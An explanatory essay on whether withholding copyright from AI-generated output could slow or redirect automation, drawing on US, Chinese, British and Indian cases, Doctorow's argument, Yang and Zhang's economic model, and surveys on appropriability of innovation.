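# Can withholding property rights from AI output slow or redirect automation?

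## What protection does the law refuse to AI output?

In the United States, copyright covers only what a human created, a rule that lawyers call the human authorship requirement. Purely AI-generated output, meaning a picture, song, text or program whose content an AI system determined, has no copyright owner there, so anyone may copy, sell or alter it without asking. A work is AI-assisted if a person contributed enough for copyright to cover at least part of it.

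An AI system may therefore cost a firm less than its illustrators or composers, but a competitor can take whatever the system produces. Some writers think this could slow automation, meaning the use of a machine for a task that a person was paid to do. Whether it does depends first on exactly what the law withholds, which is much less than all property rights.

### Copyright and the other ways to keep rivals out

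Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a work. It begins automatically when the author writes down or otherwise records the work, and generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. It covers expression, such as the words of a novel, but not the underlying ideas.

A patent covers an invention. The inventor applies to a government office, which checks that the invention is new and not obvious, and the patent then lets its owner stop everyone else from making or selling the thing, usually for 20 years from filing. In exchange the owner must publish how it works. (American patent law demands a human inventor too: as Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that an AI system cannot be one.)

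Trade secret law protects valuable information only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rival who works the secret out honestly, for example by taking the product apart, may use it. Contract protection is even narrower in one respect, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A picture library can make its customers promise not to resell its pictures, but that promise doesn't bind a stranger who finds one of them elsewhere.

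Trade secret law and contract law apply whether a human or an AI made the material. A company can protect AI-written code as a trade secret, or license AI-made pictures on its own terms.

The usual economic case for copyright starts from a public-good problem. One person can read a text without leaving less of it for anybody else, and it is hard to exclude readers who have not paid. Suppose a novelist puts $40,000 worth of time into a book and each copy costs $1 to produce. A rival who copies the finished text does not have to earn back the $40,000, so he can sell copies for barely more than $1. The novelist has to match that price and cannot recover her $40,000. If she foresees this, she will not write the book. With copyright, she can charge $9 and break even after 5,000 copies. But readers who would have paid $3 then go without, even though serving each of them would have cost only $1.

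AI lowers the cost of writing a book. If a generator can draft a comparable one for $400, the seller can recover that by selling 50 copies at $9, or by earning a margin of eight cents on each of the original 5,000. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, contains a general version of this argument: wholly AI-generated work costs so little to produce that there may be no market failure for copyright to correct. But if sellers need hardly any protection to cover their costs, withholding it should deter few of them, and so do little to slow automation. This reasoning has less force for output that stays expensive even with AI, such as a film assembled from thousands of generated shots.

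### The American rule

The leading case concerns a picture of railway tracks running through an overgrown stone arch. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register it under the title "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as sole author and stated that it had made the picture autonomously. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, did the same in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*, the appeals court denied a rehearing in May 2025, and Thaler went to the Supreme Court that October. The justices declined to take the case on 2 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*. They therefore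 left the D.C. Circuit's judgment in place without ruling on whether it was correct.

The appeals judges drew the requirement of a human author from the wording of the Copyright Act. The term of copyright runs from the author's death, certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and the application form asks for the author's nationality. Few of these provisions make sense for a machine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from a later dispute, collects the older cases. Courts had already refused copyright in a wildflower garden, rejected a Copyright Act suit brought on a monkey's behalf, and required some human creativity in a text attributed to divine beings. The most awkward precedent for both sides dates from 1884. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence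 authorship claim for artwork copyright* recounts that a printing company argued that a photograph of Oscar Wilde was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the photographer's own invention had shaped the picture. The Copyright Office cites that decision for the principle that authors are human, while Thaler cited it for the principle that mechanical production does not rule out copyright.

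The human authorship requirement grew out of disputes over photographs, gardens and animals, not jobs, and the Copyright Office traces its own written statements of it to the 1960s. When Thaler's supporters argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would hold back AI, the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, answered that they were overstating the case's importance. If the requirement does slow or steer automation, that effect is unintended, and the rule treats a picture that replaced an illustrator's commissioned work the same way as one that no illustrator would ever have drawn.

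Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution to his picture, which few commercial users would do. For everyone else, the working guide is the second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), which covers AI output. It concludes that using AI as an aid to one's own creative work does not forfeit copyright, but that prompts alone, given the technology then generally available, do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author. A person keeps copyright in any human-made expression that remains perceptible in the output, such as a drawing fed into the generator, and can gain copyright by arranging or modifying AI material creatively enough. The office decides case by case, and Mayer Brown points out that neither the agencies nor the courts have said how much human contribution is enough.

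Some commenters also told the office that protecting AI output would lead to more works being created. Others feared that a flood of such output would weaken people's incentive to create, which was the closest the proceedings came to a concern about human work. The office recommended no new law.

A dispute in the federal court in Colorado will test the position on prompts. Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which he made with the image generator Midjourney. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. He chose among the pictures Midjourney returned, asked for variations, then retouched the final one in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office accepted that he had added some creative work and offered to register that work if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. Allen declined because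 he wanted to register the whole image.

In its January 2026 brief, the government argues that Allen's 624 attempts count against him. It says he would not have needed hundreds of tries if his words had dictated the picture, and that much of the picture's form came from Midjourney's training data and the random noise the generator starts with. The U.S. Copyright Office compares him to a client who describes a program to programmers or gives a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a house. Courts have held that such clients are not authors. But they have also held that a man who gave a printing firm detailed directions for a composite map could be one, because the printer only carried them out. The dispute is largely over whether a prompt is more like the clients' descriptions or the map directions. Allen says the office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive work with Midjourney. His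 motion was still pending when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and no report of a ruling had surfaced by early December 2026.

Under the government's position, someone who spends four months on prompts alone gets no more protection than someone who spends four minutes. This matters economically because the rule gives no help when the first copy was expensive to make. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal battle at the other extreme, over who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, a stick-like internet character that came out of seven prompts.

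The Copyright Office still registers many works made with AI. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and a year later its lawyers wrote that it had registered thousands.

### A comic with a human script and AI pictures

The American rule can protect some parts of a product and not others, as it did with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kristina Kashtanova wrote and laid out the book and generated its pictures in Midjourney. The Copyright Office first registered the whole book, then reconsidered in February 2023. In its letter, excerpted on the site techyes, the office left Kashtanova the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but cancelled the registration for the pictures.

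The table applies the same approach to a similar comic and adds two kinds of picture that the office's 2025 report covers.

| Part of the comic | US copyright | What a rival may do |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and dialogue by a human writer | Yes | Borrow the general idea of the story, though not the words |
| A picture generated from prompts | No | Reprint it, sell it as a poster, put it in another comic |
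| The choice and layout of pictures and text | Yes, if creative | Reuse the pictures in a different layout |
| A generated picture that the artist partly repainted | In the repainted parts, if creative enough | Copy the parts the generator made |
| A generated picture based on the artist's own drawing | In the drawing, so far as it remains visible | Copy what the generator added |

A rival cannot reprint the book, but it can copy the AI-generated pictures if it knows which ones they are, and nothing on the page has to reveal that. Under this rule, a publisher that earns its money from the book as a whole may therefore lose little, while a studio that uses the same generator but earns its money from posters, toys and picture licences stands to lose a lot.

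### China, Britain and India

Chinese courts have been more willing to grant copyright to people who write prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023, Li had made an image with a generator and posted it online, and Liu reused it. The court found infringement because Li had determined certain details of the picture through the prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects an argument close to this one. In 2025 a court in Changshu ordered two businesses to compensate a man who had generated an image and then altered it with editing software. An American court might protect only the edits. But also in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright in Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not show enough creative input of her own.

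Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author. With today's generators, that will usually be whoever typed the prompt. This policy is roughly the reverse of the American one, and the minister who brought in the bill said its aim was to let people invest in artificial intelligence "with confidence".

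Thirty-eight years later the UK Government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the right or that it has any significant economic effect, and it proposed abolishing it, without setting a date. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred while the government monitors how the right is used. In the consultation, 78 percent of those who answered the relevant questions online opposed keeping the protection. Many came from the creative industries, and they commonly hoped that removing it would mean people no longer had to compete with AI output. This is the simplest version of the brake theory, and the respondents offered little evidence for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied that abolition would not affect it, since it does not claim copyright in what its systems produce.

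The British experience counts against a large effect, though not decisively. Lawyers had long doubted whether section 9(3) could ever apply, because a work must be "original" to qualify and British courts had come to define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, so a firm deciding in 2024 whether to replace its illustrators would have been rash to rely on it. Some organisations also expected its removal to harm them. About a third of respondents answered the question about this, and 41 percent of those foresaw harm, although the reason they gave most often was confusion over the law.

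India's statute has a similar clause, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied to register his railway picture there as well. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, records that officials invited him to name himself as author, but he insisted on naming his AI system, which he now called DABUS. The registrar rejected the application but held that the picture was original and that Thaler had caused its creation. He may therefore apply again under his own name, and could apparently own the copyright in India to a picture that anyone may copy freely in the United States.

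How far this helps an ordinary business is uncertain, because the order is limited to the facts of Thaler's application. Thaler built the system, trained it on his own photographs and started it. When an advertising agency types a request into a generator that another company built, those roles are split between different people. Nanda and Subramanian (2026) also object, in *Originality Without Authorship*, that the registrar cited cases about the "mastermind" who exercises creative control over a work, but then accepted Thaler on the different ground that he had initiated the process.

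Nobody seems to have measured whether these national differences change how much firms use AI. The closest evidence is the UK Government's remark that the United States and China both attract more AI investment than Britain, though neither has a provision like section 9(3). Three countries are a small sample, and they differ in almost everything else that attracts investment. Chinese courts also give some users protection on a different legal basis. And the comparison concerns investment in developing AI, which is weak evidence of whether a publisher, for example, will lay off its illustrators.

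A national rule also has limited effect on firms that sell abroad. Copyright is territorial, which broadly means that the law of the country where the copying takes place determines whether the maker can stop it, wherever the maker lives. If a studio in Ohio and another in Delhi both sell AI-generated wallpaper designs in America and India, rivals are free to copy either studio's designs in America, while both studios may have a claim in India if the registrar's reading holds. The American rule therefore gives the Ohio studio no reason to move its production and does not affect its Indian earnings. Nor does Indian law help the Delhi studio prevent copying in America, the larger market. Any effect of the rule on automation should depend on where a firm sells, so comparing firms by where they are based will tend to obscure it.

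### Slowing automation and redirecting it

Withholding property rights from AI output would slow automation if it reduced the total amount of work AI did. It would redirect automation if it led firms to use AI for different tasks, in different industries or with more human work attached, whether or not the total changed.

Suppose a game publisher needs 1,000 pictures a year. A hundred show characters that it also hopes to sell as toys and posters, and the other 900 are backgrounds and internal sketches that no competitor would want to copy. If AI output had full copyright, the publisher would generate all 1,000. Without that protection, it might hire illustrators for the hundred characters and generate the rest, so that AI makes a tenth fewer pictures and people gain work. Or it might still generate all 1,000 and pay illustrators to rework the characters until they qualify for copyright.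 This would redirect automation without slowing it, because human hours would rise while AI output stayed the same. The publisher might also drop the characters altogether, in which case AI would make fewer pictures and illustrators would gain no work.

No single measure can distinguish these outcomes. A fall in the number of AI-made works, or in their share of new releases, would show slowing, but it would look the same whether a publisher hired illustrators or cancelled the project. Employment, hours and pay in the exposed trades would show whether people gained. Measuring redirection requires data on which steps of a job are given to the machine and how many hours of human work go into each AI-made piece.

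Trends in these figures prove little on their own, because generators have been getting cheaper and better everywhere, which could easily outweigh the effect of a legal rule. A useful test compares similar trades under different rules, or one trade before and after a change. Britain may provide such a test if Parliament repeals section 9(3). Purely AI-generated text and pictures would then lose their special protection, while AI-made sound recordings and films would keep theirs, because British law grants the producer of a recording a separate right that requires no human creativity. If the lack of copyright deters firms, automation in British illustration should fall behind automation in recorded music after the repeal, allowing for other differences between the two trades and how much each sells abroad.

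## Why might losing copyright make a firm automate less?

A firm that replaces an illustrator with an image generator saves her fee but gives up the exclusive right to the pictures. If that right is worth more than the fee, the firm should keep hiring her. In *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance*, the legal scholars Noti-Victor and Tang (2026) argue that the future of creative labour depends more on how much copyright AI-generated works receive than on the 90-plus lawsuits creators have brought over the use of their work to train AI models.

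### Doctorow's argument about studios

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, argued that denying copyright to AI output would slow automation in *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain* (Pluralistic, 2023), published in August 2023, days after the district court ruled against Thaler. He says media companies would love to stop paying creative workers. He thinks they would switch even to software that did the job badly, because a few firms dominate each trade (he counts five publishers, four studios and three record labels) and audiences have nowhere else to go. So he doesn't expect the poor quality of AI scripts to save anyone's job.

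Doctorow thinks the same companies care even more about copyright, which might save jobs. They have campaigned for forty years to extend it, and he credits that campaign with much of the growth in their profits. A studio that generated its films with AI would not own the copyright. He concludes that a studio will keep paying writers in order to own what it sells.

He also thought the ruling would help workers whom nobody was about to replace, because it made the threat of replacement less credible. Suppose a studio would lose $50,000 in revenue by using an AI script that it could not own. A writer whose script is just as good can then charge up to $50,000 more than the AI costs and still be the better deal. (Hollywood's writers were on strike that summer, partly over AI, so the film industry offers a test of this.)

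Doctorow prefers this kind of protection to giving artists new rights, such as a right to refuse AI training. A large company can make artists sign over a new right to get work, but no contract can give the company ownership of something nobody can own. He restated the argument in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI* (Pluralistic, 2026), published in March 2026 after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case. There he presents protection more as a matter of degree, with copyright growing stronger the more that people contribute to a work. A studio that pays a writer a pittance to polish an AI script would own only the writer's changes.

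Doctorow infers a lot from how hard media companies lobby, but their lobbying suggests that copyright in their whole catalogue is worth a great deal to them. A studio that generates one new film gives up only the copyright in that film, which may be worth a fortune or almost nothing, and keeps its rights in all the old ones. Techdirt's *How Allowing Copyright On AI-Generated Works Could Destroy Creative Industries* quotes the newsletter writer Christopher Penn, who uses Disney as his example of a company with a strong reason to avoid machine-made works. But if Disney generated a picture of a character that its artists had drawn years ago, it would probably still own the character and could use that right against copiers. Disney has much more to lose by generating a new character.

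Doctorow's point about captive audiences also counts against his argument, because a company that controls how films reach viewers can presumably still charge for them to some extent, even if the law lets others copy them.

### When automation pays

For a single work, the choice comes down to a comparison of two profits. Call the revenue from a human-made work R<sub>H</sub> and its cost C<sub>H</sub>. Call the cost of the AI version C<sub>A</sub>, and let R<sub>A</sub> be what the AI version would earn if copyright covered it fully. Without copyright, the seller keeps only a fraction of R<sub>A</sub>. This fraction is the capture share, φ. If φ is 1, the lack of copyright costs the seller nothing, and if φ is 0, copiers take everything. The firm gains by automating when

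φR<sub>A</sub> − C<sub>A</sub> > R<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>H</sub>

If the two versions are equally good, both would earn the same revenue R under full copyright, and the condition becomes

C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>A</sub> > (1 − φ)R

A firm automates if it saves more in costs than it loses in revenue. Doctorow claims that studios would lose more than they saved.

Suppose a small publisher has an illustrated puzzle book that would bring in $10,000. With a human illustrator, the book costs $8,000 to produce, leaving a profit of $2,000. An AI version costs $200. If copying takes away 60 percent of the AI version's revenue, so that φ is 0.4, it brings in $4,000 and makes a profit of $3,800, nearly twice that of the human-illustrated version.

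Suppose a toy company expects $1 million in revenue from a new character. Its designers cost $100,000 and a generator would cost $5,000. With φ again at 0.4, the AI character would earn a profit of $395,000 and the human one $900,000, so the company keeps its designers even though they cost twenty times as much as the generator.

The puzzle-book publisher should automate if φ is above 0.22, while the toy company needs a φ of just over 0.9, because automating saves the publisher 78 percent of its revenue and the toy company less than 10 percent. A lack of copyright should therefore deter automation most where creative labour is a small part of the cost of a valuable product. This description fits a studio with a hit franchise better than it fits most creative work, since most books sell very few copies, as de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) point out in *Intellectual Property and Creative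 Machines*, and songs and films follow the same pattern.

Firms also have to decide whether to automate before they know which works will succeed, whereas copiers can wait for the sales figures. Copiers have little reason to copy a flop, so φ is probably close to 1 for works that fail and lowest for those that succeed. A toy company that launches fifty characters in the hope that one succeeds would then lose the most revenue on the one that pays for all the others. Doctorow's argument is therefore stronger for businesses that depend on a few hits.

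### Work that nobody would copy

For much paid creative work, φ is close to 1 with or without copyright. A shop's leaflet for a weekend sale brings in customers even if a rival copies the drawing on it, and the leaflet is worthless once the sale ends. A company that writes a manual for its own staff doesn't sell the manual, so it has no sales to lose to a copier. If a copywriter charges $300 for the leaflet and an AI system produces an equally effective one for $1, the shop saves $299 and loses nothing from the lack of copyright.

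Doctorow accepts in his 2026 Pluralistic essay that the lack of copyright doesn't matter to people who generate pictures for their own amusement, or to writers who brainstorm with a chatbot but don't use its words in the final text. He thinks these uses do creative workers no harm. But firms also pay people to produce rough sketches, internal reports and throwaway advertisements, and the human authorship requirement gives firms almost no reason to keep paying people for this work.

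If firms do respond to the requirement, AI should therefore spread first through this kind of work. That would redirect automation and might slow it only slightly.

### A model with creators of different skill

The examples so far treat the AI version as a perfect substitute. In practice a skilled illustrator may do better than the generator and a poor one worse. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, which they revised in December 2025, build this into a mathematical model. Each creator makes one work or none. A work is either good, in which case it is worth 1 to consumers, or bad and worth nothing. A creator chooses between three expected payoffs:

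- working by hand: βx − c<sub>H</sub>
- using AI: φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c<sub>A</sub> − p
- making nothing: 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the creator's skill, which is the chance that a work made by hand turns out good. It runs evenly from 0 to 1 across all creators.
- β is the share of a good work's value that its maker can collect as income under full copyright.
- φ is the capture share. Yang and Zhang treat it as the degree of copyright that the law gives AI works. They keep it above zero even without any copyright, because a creator can still sell an AI work directly to a publisher, for example.
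- X is the quality of the AI model, from 0 to 1.
- λ is the degree of automation, meaning how far the result depends on the AI model rather than on the person using it.
- c<sub>H</sub> is the cost of making a work by hand, c<sub>A</sub> is the creator's own cost when using AI, and p is the price of the AI service.

The part in square brackets is the chance that an AI work turns out good, an average of the model's quality and the creator's skill.

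Yang and Zhang prove that two skill thresholds determine what creators choose to do. The least skilled make nothing, those in the middle use AI, and the most skilled work by hand, though any of these groups may be empty. This happens because an extra unit of skill adds β to the payoff from working by hand but only φβ(1 − λ) to the payoff from using AI, so above some level of skill, working by hand may have the higher payoff.

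The paper's numerical examples use c<sub>H</sub> = 0.3, c<sub>A</sub> = 0.05, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.6. These values illustrate the model and are not estimated from data. Suppose also that X is 0.4, the AI service is free (p = 0) and φ is 0.6. A creator with skill 0.8 expects 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.18 by hand. With AI, the chance of a good work drops to 0.56 and the payoff to about 0.15, so this creator works by hand. A creator with skill 0.7 expects 0.12 by hand and about 0.14 with AI, so uses AI. The two payoffs are equal at a skill of about 0.74, and everyone below that level uses AI.

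The table shows the same calculation for other capture shares and for a much better AI model. The figures are percentages of all creators, calculated from Yang and Zhang's equations. Because of rounding, they do not always add up to 100.

| Capture share (φ) | Model quality 0.4: use AI / work by hand / make nothing | Model quality 0.9: use AI / work by hand / make nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
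| 0.6 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 / 4 |

Without AI, creators with skill below 0.5 could not cover their costs, so half of all creators would work by hand and half would make nothing. Only some of the AI use in the table therefore replaces human work. With the weaker model and φ at 0.3, 46 percent of creators use AI, but most of them would otherwise have made nothing. Nearly nine-tenths of those who would have worked by hand without AI still do so, compared with none when φ is 1. In this example, weak protection roughly halves AI use and prevents most of the replacement of human work, about as good a result as supporters of the brake could hope for.

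It does not survive a better model very well. At a quality of 0.9 and φ at 0.6, AI replaces almost all handwork. The capture share below which nobody uses AI also falls. To find it, take the creator who only just breaks even by hand, with skill c<sub>H</sub>/β. This person has the most to gain from AI, so if AI doesn't pay here, it doesn't pay for anyone. Putting that skill into the AI payoff and setting the result to zero gives

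φ = (c<sub>A</sub> + p) / [λβX + (1 − λ)c<sub>H</sub>]

This threshold is about 0.19 with the weaker model and about 0.11 with the better one. Between those values, the law stops all use of the weaker model but doesn't stop use of the better one. Making AI cheaper to use has a similar effect. If models keep improving, the lack of copyright must cost sellers increasingly more to have the same effect on automation.

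The model leaves out several things that matter for the size of the effect. Its creators are self-employed, so it doesn't include firing. Yang and Zhang assume that others can tell AI works from human ones, citing labelling laws in China and California. If sellers can pass AI work off as human, φ is effectively close to 1. The model also leaves out price competition between human and AI works, since a good human work earns β however many AI works come onto the market.

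### Stronger protection can hold back later models

Yang and Zhang's model has a second period, in which an AI company uses new training data to improve its system. They assume that only good human-made works are useful for this, since training on AI output can make models worse. The effect of copyright for AI output depends on how much unused human-made material is left from the first period. If none is left and the company may train on copyrighted works for free, stronger copyright for AI output leads to a worse AI model in the second period, because it draws creators away from making works without AI and so leaves the company fewer human-made works to train on.

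Their equations show how large this could be. If everyone with skill above t works by hand, they produce Q = (1 − t²)/2 good works. Training on all of them raises the model's quality from X to

1 − (1 − X)e<sup>−kQ</sup>

where k measures how efficiently the company trains, and is 5 in most of their examples. Start from a quality of 0.4. If φ is 1, nobody works by hand and the model stays at 0.4. If φ is 0.6, it improves to about 0.81, and if φ is 0.3, to about 0.89. In the second period AI use then rises from 74 to 93 percent of creators if φ is 0.6, and from 46 to 66 percent if φ is 0.3. In this example, withholding copyright slows automation at first but also helps to produce a better model, which undoes part of the effect.

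The result depends on its assumptions. If the company has to pay for training data, strengthening protection first raises the AI's later quality and then lowers it, because greater demand for AI also makes the company willing to buy more data. If plenty of old data remains, the data shortage never arises. The economic model also leaves out improvements from better algorithms or user feedback, either of which would make future AI less dependent on the work people do by hand today.

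### If AI works cost almost nothing to make

The main economic objection to the idea that losing copyright slows automation is that works which cost almost nothing to make don't need copyright. The UK Government also raised this objection, and Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel set it out in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by a group of economists that the Copyright Office published in February 2025 without endorsing its views. Reimers and Waldfogel add that if people would produce plenty of AI works anyway, copyright would only make the works harder for the public to get.

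Suppose a generated song costs $2 to make and would earn $100 under full copyright. Even if it earns only 5% of that without copyright (φ = 0.05), it brings in $5, so somebody will release it. But a record label deciding whether to replace its songwriters will compare the profit from each kind of song. If a human-written song costs the label $10,000 and earns $50,000, the label won't give up that $40,000 profit for the $3 it would make on the AI song.

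The objection is stronger when the two kinds of song compete. Hobbyists and start-ups have no songwriters, so for them a $3 profit is better than nothing. If enough of them release generated songs and listeners don't mind the difference, the label's human-written song may earn $9,000 instead of $50,000. It then no longer covers its cost, and the songwriter loses the work even though the label never generated a song. Doctorow's argument applies to companies that already employ people, but withholding copyright does little to protect those people from competitors that never employed any.

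In an example from Reimers and Waldfogel, a recording artist who would have commissioned a song may instead use a much cheaper AI song if it is good enough. The artist may care little about owning the song, since the recording and concerts also bring in money. They add that another musician, who could never have afforded a songwriter, might now make a record, and that in that case AI displaces nobody.

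Like Doctorow, they nevertheless expect copyright for AI works to encourage more such works and so displace more human work. They disagree with him about how large the effect is, and they call the question of whether AI works still have a cost-recovery problem "largely unstudied".

### The case for granting rights

De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that a blanket refusal of rights is unlikely to be good for society. Waldfogel, who also contributed to the argument from low costs, is one of them. They point out that creating a work often costs less than turning it into a finished product. A producer might generate a film script for a few dollars and then need $20 million to shoot it. Copyright would cover what the director and the actors add, but a rival could shoot the same script, so investors may hesitate even though the script cost little to generate.

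Copyright also makes unfinished work easier to trade. The people who write scripts rarely film them, so a writer with an AI-generated script has to show it to a producer to sell it, and without copyright the producer might use it without paying. Finally, if AI output is hard to sell, customers may pay less for the systems that generate it, which would weaken the incentive to develop them. But De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that a developer selling access to its system as an online service can set its price even if the output has little or no copyright protection.

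All three arguments imply that withholding rights reduces investment in AI or its use, which is what supporters of the brake want. According to Yang and Zhang, a judge in one of the Chinese copyright cases used the same reasoning to defend protection, saying in an interview that it could encourage people to use AI and so attract investment. The disagreement is therefore partly about aims. De Rassenfosse and colleagues hold that a company developing a vaccine should use pharmacologists or an AI system depending on which is more efficient, and that intellectual property law should not favor either, though they acknowledge that a society may have ethical reasons to prefer human creation. Someone who wants to protect pharmacologists' jobs would want the law to favor the pharmacologists.

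They also expect that firms denied rights would limit how they use AI so that they can still claim ownership, or hide its role. Limited use would be a form of redirection. Hiding AI's role would not help workers, and would make it harder to find out how far automation had gone.

Consumers may have different interests from sellers. In Yang and Zhang's model, when training data is plentiful, stronger protection for AI works always raises the income of creators, including those who use AI. But it also lets creators charge consumers more, and may lead some skilled people to switch from good handwork to cheaper, worse AI work. In Yang and Zhang's examples with scarce data, a government that cares only about consumers would choose the weakest protection available.

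### The fear of mass ownership

Opponents of granting rights see little need for the extra incentive. Elmahjub (2025) argues in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that people already have strong reasons to build and use AI systems, and that a professional will polish AI output because clients expect good work. Copyright in the whole result would reward the user for far more than the polishing. He does not measure these incentives, but he places the burden of proof on those who want a new right. The Copyright Office likewise concluded that nobody had made the case for extra protection and recommended no new law, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*.

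Opponents also fear that companies would claim enormous numbers of works. In the Techdirt article, Penn imagines using AI to produce a billion variations on a short tune. He argues that if he owned them all, every musician would have to check new songs against his catalogue and pay him for any match. The companies with the most computing power could claim the most music.

Several readers of the article pointed out that copyright infringement requires copying, so someone who independently writes the same tune has not infringed. In patent law, by contrast, independent invention is no defence. According to the economists' volume, courts require the owner to show that the other person had an opportunity to copy, and then usually require the accused to prove independent creation. Penn would struggle to show that a musician had come across one particular tune among a billion that nobody had played.

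Another reader replied that a claim can do damage without reaching a verdict. A musician who cannot afford a lawyer may pay to settle a bad claim, and a platform such as YouTube may penalise an account simply on the word of an influential company. Elmahjub worries about a problem that would arise even without bad faith. There would be billions of works whose owners nobody could identify, and people would avoid using them for fear of a lawsuit.

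If the law granted full rights in AI output, φ would rise and AI works would earn more. Human creators would also have to spend more on checking their work and answering copyright claims, which would make the human version more expensive. This added cost would increase the effect of copyright on automation, though it is hard to judge by how much.

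## How much does invention depend on legal exclusivity?

The capture share φ depends on how well a seller can make money from something that anyone may copy. Economists have long studied this problem for inventions under the name "appropriability", meaning how much of the profit from an invention its maker can keep when others could copy it. Most of their evidence concerns patents and human inventors, but it covers more than a hundred industries, and some of it comes from countries that had no patents.

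### Who profits when copying is easy

Firms that invent something often make little money from it, while their customers and imitators do well. In his still influential paper *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argues that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to profit from a product, such as factories, distribution, a brand or an audience.

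One of his examples is RC Cola, a small American drinks company that sold cola in a can, and later a diet cola, before Coca-Cola and Pepsi did. Both larger companies soon copied these products. Nobody could own the idea of a diet cola, so the advantage passed to the companies with the bottling plants, shelf space and advertising budgets.

According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a later account of the same framework, the share of value an innovator can keep depends mainly on the nature of the technology and how well legal protection works. An industrial process inside a locked factory is hard to copy even without a patent. A pill is easy to copy, but a patent can prevent copying. A purely AI-generated picture is easy to copy and has no copyright, so its seller has to rely on complementary assets.

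Suppose a two-person studio generates a popular birthday card. Without copyright, a card company with racks in 4,000 shops can print the same design a month later. If the card company generates the design instead, the studio is also free to copy it but has no racks to sell the copies from. The lack of copyright might cost the studio nine-tenths of its revenue and the card company only a tenth.

The large publishers and film studios in Doctorow's argument own the most complementary assets, so they may need copyright in any one work less than a newcomer does. They also employ many of the people whose jobs are at stake. Withholding copyright could therefore discourage AI use less at these companies than at start-ups.

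### The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys

Around the time Teece was arguing from examples, a group based at Yale surveyed research managers on how their industries protected new products and processes. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business, about 42 percent of those the group tried to reach. Each manager described what was typical of the industry, rather than of their own firm, and rated each kind of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

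Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, report a larger survey of 1,478 research laboratories that Carnegie Mellon University ran in 1994. They replaced the seven-point scale with a more concrete question, asking managers to estimate for what percentage of their innovations over the previous three years each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The analysis leaves out the smallest firms.

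The table gives the average answers. A product is something the firm sells, while a process is a way of making it.

| Method of protection | Yale: products (1–7) | Yale: processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon: products | Carnegie Mellon: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
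| Cutting costs through experience | 5.1 | 5.0 | not listed | not listed |
| Manufacturing capability | not listed | not listed | 46% | 43% |
| Legal means other than patents | not listed | not listed | 21% | 15% |

Lead time, the head start a firm has before imitators arrive, scores higher than patents in every column, and so do sales and service. In the Yale survey, secrecy scores higher for processes than for products, which makes sense because a firm can hide what happens in its factory more easily than the products it sells.

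The main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally "invent around" them by finding a different way to do the same thing. In 60 percent of the industries in the Yale survey, managers rated this above 5 out of 7 as a limitation. It was also the reason managers in the Carnegie Mellon survey gave most often for not patenting their latest unpatented invention. Many also disliked having to publish how the invention worked.

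The percentages in the Carnegie Mellon columns add up to far more than 100 because firms use several methods together, sometimes on the same invention. A chemical company may patent one part of a process and keep another secret. Or it may keep a product secret until launch, then rely on a patent and heavy marketing. Losing patents could still hurt a firm even where they score low because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a patent may add enough to the other methods to be worth having.

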